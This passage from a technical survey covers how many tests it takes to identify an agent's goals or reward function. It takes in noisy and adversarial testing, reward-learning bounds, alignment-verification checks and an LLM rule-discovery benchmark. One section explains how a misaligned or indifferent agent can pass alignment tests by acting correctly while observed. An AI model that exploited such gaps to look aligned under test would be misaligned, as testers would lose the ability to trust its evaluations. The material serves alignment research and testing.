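With noise, a response rules out no candidate, so EC² can't cut any edges. Chen and colleagues show that an obvious replacement, multiplying each edge's weight by the probabilities of the response under its two candidates, can rank an uninformative test above an informative one. Suppose three candidates have probabilities 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, and the first two form one group. A coin flip unrelated to the candidates then ranks above an error-free test that separates the first candidate from the others, because the coin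 flip is expected to reduce the total edge weight by 0.18 and the test by only 0.112.

Their algorithm, *ECED* (equivalence class edge discounting), multiplies each candidate's score by the probability the candidate gave to the observed response, divided by the probability of its most likely response. If a candidate predicts "yes" with probability 0.9, a "yes" leaves its score unchanged and a "no" multiplies it by 0.1/0.9, or 1/9. When scoring a test, ECED also subtracts any reduction that would occur even if the test carried no information. In the example, the coin flip now scores zero and the useful test still scores 0.112.

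Suppose there are n candidates, and the noisiest test has an error rate of ε. Let k be the worst-case number of tests in the best plan for a somewhat stricter error target than δ. Chen and colleagues prove that ECED needs at most on the order of

k/(1 − 2ε)² · (log(kn/δ) · log(n/δ))²

tests. Noise multiplies this bound by 1.6 at an error rate of 10% and by 25 at 40%. The squared logarithms are a bigger problem for short lists. With eight candidates, δ = 0.01 and k = 20, they already come to more than 4,000. The theorem also can't help if the available tests are too few to reach the stricter target. With one maze per length, for example, even the best plan for the threshold table is wrong 24% of the time.

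The "correlated" tests in the paper's title depend on each other because candidates in the same group predict different responses. The theorem assumes that errors are independent once the candidate is fixed. A tester who suspects that errors share a cause can include that cause in the candidates, for example by listing "goal 5, misled by the floor colour at 4 steps" separately from plain "goal 5". The errors are then independent for each candidate, and both candidates belong to the group for goal 5.

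Chen and colleagues ran simulations with six economic theories of risky choice and about 16,000 possible tests. ECED and the simpler rule that failed in the three-candidate example did about equally well. In a second task, which used pairwise comparisons to learn preferences, ECED consistently did better than every alternative, and the simpler rule did poorly. When responses were almost deterministic, ECED reached zero error after about 12 tests, but it needed many more as the noise increased.

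### Approximate answers under persistent noise

Hanneke's 2007 paper gave the first nontrivial general upper bound on the number of tests needed for approximate identification under persistent noise. The bound uses a generalisation of the extended teaching dimension.

Large amounts of noise still require many tests. *Robust Interactive Learning* shows that if errors may fall anywhere, the minimum number of queries still grows with the square of the best goal's error rate. This minimum holds even if queries broader than single tests are allowed.

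### The Rényi–Ulam game

An adversary who chooses the errors can do more damage than random errors would. The standard model is a guessing game that Rényi and Ulam proposed independently. Ulam asked how many yes-or-no questions it takes to find a number between one and a million if one answer may be a lie. *A simple solution to Ulam's liar game with one lie* (2007) credits Pelc with the answer, 25.

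A counting argument gives the lower bound. With q questions, the responder can lie on any one of them or not at all, so each number can produce q + 1 patterns of answers. Different numbers must produce different patterns, which requires

N(q + 1) ≤ 2^q.

For a million numbers, 24 questions are too few because the 25 million patterns exceed 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million. With 25 questions, the 26 million patterns fit within 2²⁵, or about 33.6 million. Without lies, 20 questions are enough.

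For eight goals, the same formula gives a minimum of six tests. Six are enough if the tester can ask any yes-or-no question. The tester asks for each of the three binary digits of the goal's number, then asks whether the two digits in each of the three pairs differ. Any two goals then differ on at least three answers, as the 2e + 1 condition requires for one error.

In the game, the tester may repeat a question, and one lie affects only one answer. A persistent error would affect every repeat, so she must use a different maze each time. To find a threshold goal when at most one maze misleads the agent, she runs two mazes of each length that binary search chooses. If the agent's two responses agree, they must be right. If they differ, a third maze of the same length shows which is right, and she needs only one maze per length after that. This takes at most seven tests, which happens when the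 responses differ at the last length. No plan that uses only detours can guarantee success in six.

*Propositional dynamic logic for searching games with errors* (2014) describes the state of the game by counting how many answers contradict each candidate. With one lie allowed, two contradictions eliminate a candidate.

In the trigger table, a test without a deviation contradicts only one trigger. Confirming that the agent has no trigger therefore takes two versions of each situation, or 14 tests. If the 14th test produces a deviation, goal 0 and the last trigger have each been contradicted once, and the tester needs a 15th test. Fraknói, Márton and colleagues (2021), in *On the Rényi–Ulam Game with Restricted Size Queries*, study games in which each question may cover at most k numbers and the responder may lie up to ℓ times. When k = 1, each question can cover only one candidate, like the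 tests for triggers.

### Comparing the three kinds of error

The table below compares the worst-case number of tests for the two worked tables. Random errors occur at a rate of 10%, and a "version" is a different maze or situation that tests the same thing.

| Errors | What the tester can achieve | Threshold table | Trigger table |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | certainty | 3 | 7 |
| Independent | 99% confidence, by repeating tests | 21 | 63 |
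| Persistent, independent between versions | 99% confidence, with seven versions of each detour or nine of each trigger situation | 21 | 63 |
| Persistent, identical in all versions | 76% accuracy for thresholds and 65% for triggers, under a uniform prior | 7 | 7 |
| Adversarial, at most one wrong test | certainty, with three versions of each test | 7 | 15 |

Adversarial errors seem to require fewer tests here than random ones only because the tester knows that there is at most one. At an error rate of 10%, seven tests contain two or more errors 15% of the time, and a tester using the seven-test plan could then identify the wrong goal.

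## Query counts for agents that maximise a reward

An agent that maximises a reward has a *policy*, which assigns an action to every state. A tester who builds an environment with 1,000 states and sees the whole policy observes up to 1,000 choices. Much of the theory on reward functions counts this as one query, so its totals are far lower than counts of individual choices.

### Finding a reward by binary search

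Amin and Singh study a tester who can connect a fixed set of d states in any way she likes. The agent's reward function assigns a number to each state, and the agent always acts optimally. Shifting or rescaling all the rewards doesn't change its behaviour, so the tester can assume the worst state has reward 0 and the best has reward 1, though she doesn't yet know which states these are.

A knockout tournament finds the state the agent values most. The tester divides the states into pairs, and in each state the agent can either stay or move to the other state in the pair. Its choices show which of the two it values more. One environment holds all the pairs in a round, so each environment halves the number of states left. A second tournament finds the state the agent values least.

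To measure the reward of each remaining state, the tester offers the agent a choice there. The agent can stay in the state forever, or take a gamble that sends it permanently to the best state with probability q and to the worst with probability 1 − q. Staying gives the state's reward at every step, while the gamble gives q per step on average. The agent therefore gambles if q is higher than the state's reward and stays if q is lower.

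Suppose a state's reward is 0.3. The agent accepts a gamble with q = 0.5, so the reward is at most 0.5. It declines one with q = 0.25 and accepts one with q = 0.375, which places the reward between 0.25 and 0.375. Each new environment halves the range. The tester can set different odds in every state, and so can measure all the rewards with the same few environments.

For a tolerance of ε, the total number of environments is on the order of log(d/ε). With 1,000 states and ε = 0.01, the two tournaments take ten environments each and the gambles take six, for a total of 26.

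The counting bound is much lower when the tester sees whole policies instead of single responses. At this tolerance, each of the 998 unknown rewards has about 50 distinguishable values, which gives 50⁹⁹⁸ candidate reward functions. Finding the right one would take at least 5,633 single yes-or-no responses. A policy provides 998 responses at once, so the bound falls to six environments, the same number that the gambles take.

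Assuming that the tester sees whole policies is a strong assumption, and Amin and Singh note that in many settings the tester sees only the path the agent takes. In a gamble environment, an agent that starts in one state either stays there or ends up in the best or worst state, so its path reveals just one choice. The 26 environments contain about 8,000 comparisons, so a tester who sees only paths would need a separate run for each.

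### When the tester can't build every environment

Few testers can change an environment however they like. An experimenter who studies a mouse can move the walls of a maze, but she can't make a single step carry the mouse from one corner to the opposite corner. She therefore can't set up the gambles that the binary search needs. Several reward functions may still fit the agent's behaviour even after she has tried every environment available to her.

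Amin and Singh therefore measure progress by the volume of the set of reward functions that still fit, or by its probability under a prior. Their greedy rule picks the environment that eliminates the most volume even if the agent shows the least helpful policy. If the best plan with n environments is sure to eliminate a volume V, the greedy rule eliminates at least V − ε within

n · ln(V/ε)

environments. For example, if the best five-environment plan is sure to eliminate 99% of the possible rewards, the greedy rule eliminates at least 98% within 23 environments. The guarantee is relative to what the available environments can do.

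Computing the greedy choice exactly is usually impractical, so Amin and Singh estimate it from random samples of environments and rewards. They ran simulations on 10 × 10 mazes in which one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the others had none. With a single maze, the largest error on any square exceeded 5, even for the best of many combinations of maze and settings. They report that choosing further mazes to shrink the set of remaining candidates was effective for identifying the rewards.

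### Adding a known reward

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) avoids the tournaments by letting the tester add her own reward. The paper describes a machine that learns a person's preferences by watching them act, but the result applies equally to a tester watching an agent.

The agent maximises the sum of its own reward and a reward set by the tester. In every state it can stay or move to a reference state, where the total reward is always zero. If the tester subtracts 0.4 from a state's reward, staying shows that the agent's own reward there is at least 0.4, and leaving shows that it is at most 0.4. Each task can test every state at once, so a binary search over the tester's rewards finds the agent's reward in every state to within ε. This takes on the order of log(1/ε) tasks, regardless of the number of states. If the rewards lie between −1 and 1 and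 the tolerance is 1% of that range, six tasks are enough.

The added reward also gives the tester a unit of measurement. Doubling all of an agent's own rewards now changes its behaviour, because it takes a larger added reward to draw the agent away from a state it likes. The only remaining ambiguity is a constant added to the reward of every state. But the method works only if the agent values the added reward as the tester assumes. If the agent gives it half the weight she expects, her estimates will be double the true rewards.

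A tester who can't choose the tasks may never find the reward, because the same task could come up every time. She can still learn to predict the agent. In Amin and colleagues' version of this problem, the learner proposes a policy for each new task and sees the right one only if the proposal falls short by more than ε. The number of such mistakes is at most on the order of

d² · log(d/ε).

The learner keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, that contains every reward function still possible, and acts as if the one at its centre were correct. Each mistake rules out everything on one side of a plane through the centre, and the learner finds the smallest ellipsoid around the rest. With ten unknown rewards, the proof guarantees only that each new ellipsoid is at least about 4% smaller than the last. For ε = 0.01, the formula gives about 690 mistakes, up to a constant factor.

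### Checking a known reward with two environments

In Brown and colleagues' work, the tester already knows which reward function the agent should have and only wants to check the agent against it. The agent meets their standard, *ε-value alignment*, if its expected discounted total reward from every starting state, scored by the tester's reward function, is within ε of the best possible total.

If the agent maximises some reward function, the tester can check this standard with the same kind of gamble, using just two environments:

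1. In one environment, the chance q in each state is slightly below the reward that the state should have. The agent passes if it stays in every state.
2. In the other, q is slightly above that reward. The agent passes if it gambles in every state.

The gap between q and the expected reward is ε(1 − γ)/2, where γ is the discount rate. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.2, the gap is 0.01. For a state with a reward of 0.3, the agent should therefore decline q = 0.29 and accept q = 0.31.

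If the agent passes in both environments, it has the same best and worst states as the tester, and it values every other state within 0.01 of the value she gives it. An error of 0.01 per step adds up to at most 0.01/(1 − γ) over an infinite discounted future, which is 0.1 when γ = 0.9. The agent may undervalue the best policy by 0.1 and overvalue its own by 0.1, so its policy is at most 0.2 worse than the best one. This holds in every environment with the same states and rewards, whatever its actions and layout. Keeping the same bound as γ approaches 1 requires a tolerance smaller than 0.01, so the tester has to set the tolerance for the largest γ she cares about.

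Checking is cheaper than finding because the tester knows where the agent should switch from staying to gambling. She tests just below and just above that point instead of searching for it. Each state works like a goal in the threshold table, whose teaching dimension is 2. For 1,000 states and a tolerance of 1% of the reward range, the counts are:

| Task | Environments, if the tester sees whole policies | Single choices |
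|---|---|---|
| Find the reward | 26 | about 8,000 |
| Find the reward, with a known reward added | 6 | about 6,000 |
| Check one reward | 2 | about 2,000 |

Brown and colleagues contrast the constant number of queries their check needs with the logarithmic number needed to find a reward. If we count single choices instead of queries, both numbers grow at least in proportion to the number of states, and checking takes about a quarter as many choices as finding in this example.

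An agent that fails the check may still be aligned. If it values the 0.3 state at 0.315 and agrees with the tester about all the others, it declines q = 0.31 and fails, but it never loses more than the 0.2 allowed, since its loss is at most 0.15. Conversely, an agent that values every state equally can pass by luck, and the proof doesn't cover such agents.

Occasional mistakes are a bigger practical problem. To pass the check, the agent has to get all 1,996 choices right. An agent that has exactly the right reward but errs once in a thousand choices would pass only 14% of the time.

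### Why single actions can't prove alignment

The two-environment check assumes that the agent always maximises some reward, which links its choices in different states. Without this assumption, an agent may behave well in every state the tester has tried and badly in the next one.

Brown and colleagues prove that if an agent acts partly at random, no finite number of observed actions can establish exact alignment, even in an environment with only a few states. The agent may choose a right action every time the tester looks. If it errs 1% of the time in some state, it passes 100 queries there with probability 37%. The tester needs 459 queries to reduce this probability to 1%, and no finite number reduces it to zero. She could determine whether the agent is exactly aligned if she could read the probability of every action in every state.

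A single action is not conclusive even if we assume that the agent maximises a reward. The agent may be indifferent between a right action and a wrong one, and so take the right one during the test and the wrong one later.

### Tests in gridworlds and a driving simulator

Brown and colleagues also look for short tests within a single environment that the tester can't change. They assume the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as the colour of a square. Each preference between two paths then limits the weights the agent can have. The tester wants the fewest questions whose answers together guarantee that everything the agent considers optimal is also optimal for her.

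In one of their examples, set on a small island, the agent's reward is 50 at the goal square, −1 for each square of land and −50 for each square of water. Two questions about pairs of paths are enough to verify any agent that maximises a reward of this form. One checks that the agent would rather reach the goal than spend longer on land, and the other checks that it prefers land to water.

If the tester can only ask which action the agent would take in a given square, she has to rely on heuristics. Brown and colleagues compared three ways to choose the squares:

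- *Critical states*: squares where the best action is much better than the average one.
- *Teaching paths*: squares along a small set of paths that would teach the reward to a learner.
- *Limiting squares*: squares where choosing the best action places the tightest limits on the weights.

Experiments on random gridworlds measured how often misaligned agents passed the tests, which are designed so that no aligned agent fails. Tests that asked directly for the reward weights, or for preferences between paths, never passed a misaligned agent. Tests using teaching paths were nearly as accurate but occasionally passed one. Tests using limiting squares needed fewer questions but passed more misaligned agents. Tests using critical states needed far more questions, and the number grew with the size of the grid even when the reward was no more complex.

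In a driving simulator experiment, the tester could not write down her own reward function. A program gave her pairs of trajectories to compare, then turned her answers into a test for agents. When another program simulated the tester, the best tests classified every agent correctly. One of them used six of the 100 questions that the simulated tester had answered. Collecting more than 50 answers improved accuracy very little.

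Results were much weaker with real preferences. In a pilot study where Brown and colleagues supplied the preferences themselves, the best accuracy was 72%. They aimed for equal numbers of aligned and misaligned agents, so guessing would score about 50%. The 72% is uncertain because they labelled a reward function as aligned if the trajectory it produced looked reasonable to them. Longer tests tended to fail aligned agents. Removing questions helped at first, but eventually let too many misaligned agents pass.

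### Noisy answers and the response margin

The two-environment check makes every choice a near tie, where a softmax agent is least consistent. If such an agent picks the better of two options only 55% of the time, telling one pair of goals apart takes about 230 runs, based on the earlier softmax calculation.

Kong and Yang (2023), in *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning*, prove a bound that depends on consistency in the same way. A human teacher labels actions as good or bad, and each label is right with probability more than 1/2 + Δ. The *margin* Δ is 0.3 if the teacher is right at least 80% of the time. To learn the right label for every action in a pool with probability 1 − δ, a program needs on the order of

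(D² + D · log(1/δ)) / Δ²

labels, apart from logarithmic factors in D. Here D measures the complexity of the possible response patterns. For weighted sums of features, it is at most proportional to the number of features. Halving the margin quadruples the bound.

The program selects the actions on which the remaining response models' predictions differ most. This choice doesn't depend on the labels, so the program can send the teacher all the questions in one batch. Estimating every response probability to within Δ is enough to determine the right label throughout the pool, so the bound doesn't grow when the user wants a better policy.

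In Kong and Yang's simulations, finding a policy within 0.02 of the best took about 70 labels with active selection and about 200 without it. With the number of labels fixed, the average error fell from 0.05 at a margin of 0.02 to 0.005 at a margin of 0.1.

These labels come from a teacher, not from an agent under test. If an agent's responses follow the same model, the bound applies to them too. But the tester learns only which response the agent favours in each situation, and several reward functions may fit the same responses.

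### Choosing from a finite list of reward functions

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) also tries to learn what a user wants, starting from a million candidate reward functions. Each question offers the user a few reward functions, and she picks the one that leads to the best behaviour in a training environment.

Suppose the user designs a flight-booking program but forgets to penalise overnight flights. She doesn't notice because the program correctly picks a $7 nonstop flight in the training environment. The program can then ask her to choose between two reward functions that both lead to worse flights, one to a $6 overnight flight and the other to an $8 daytime flight. When she chooses the second, the program can infer that she dislikes overnight flights. Asking her to pick the best reward function from the whole list would not reveal this, however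 often the program repeated the question, because her answer depends only on what is best in the training environment.

By the counting bound, the program needs at least 20 questions with two options each, or nine with five options each. Random errors in the user's choices raise this number.

Mindermann and colleagues simulated users who chose by a softmax rule, and asked them 20 questions in each experiment. One task was to choose among 100 flights with 20 features each. The other was to move around a grid with 20 objects, some of which the user wanted to approach and others to avoid. After each question, they measured how well the program acted in new environments.

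One experiment compared small random questions with repeated choices from a full list of 10,000 reward functions. The full list worked better at first, but the small questions overtook it after as few as five questions. In a separate experiment, choosing questions for their expected information gain did substantially better than choosing them at random. The advantage grew over time, because a random question is unlikely to concern the few points still in doubt. Building each question by repeatedly adding the most informative option worked as well as searching through 10,000 random questions.

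In another experiment, the true goal was not among the candidates. The true reward depended on combinations of features, but every candidate was a simple weighted sum of features. The program became confident in its answer and still performed poorly in new environments.

### Language models as testers

Language models can also take the tester's role. *Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ORACLE, a benchmark of 96 hidden rules that govern computer programs, logic circuits, mechanical systems, ciphers, puzzles and opponents in games. A model tries 10 or 20 inputs and observes the outputs. In most tasks it then has to predict the outputs for new inputs, but in the puzzles it has to name the hidden answer and in the games it has to beat the opponent.

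OpenAI's o3 did best among 19 models, scoring above 70% on most of the easy rules and about 40% on most of the hard ones. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. Yin and colleagues also develop a framework for calculating the minimum number of queries. The benchmark scores, however, measure how well a model does after a fixed number of inputs, not how many inputs it would need to identify the rule.

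Yin and colleagues raised the number of inputs from 10 to 20 and also allowed a second attempt at each prediction. Average accuracy improved by over 10% for programs, circuits and puzzles, but hardly at all for the other three kinds. Because they made both changes together, some of the improvement may come from the second attempt.

Yin and colleagues also tested whether models use earlier outputs to choose later inputs. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3-mini and o4-mini worked on circuits and ciphers, seeing either each output immediately or all the outputs together at the end. They scored about the same either way, which Yin and colleagues take as strong evidence that the models can't adapt their strategies effectively. On one circuit with eight inputs, o4-mini mostly switched on one input at a time, in order, and scored zero under both conditions.

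Equal scores alone are weaker evidence than this suggests, because adapting lowers the worst case for the threshold table but not for the trigger table. Equal scores are evidence of a poor strategy only if the hidden rules resemble the threshold table.
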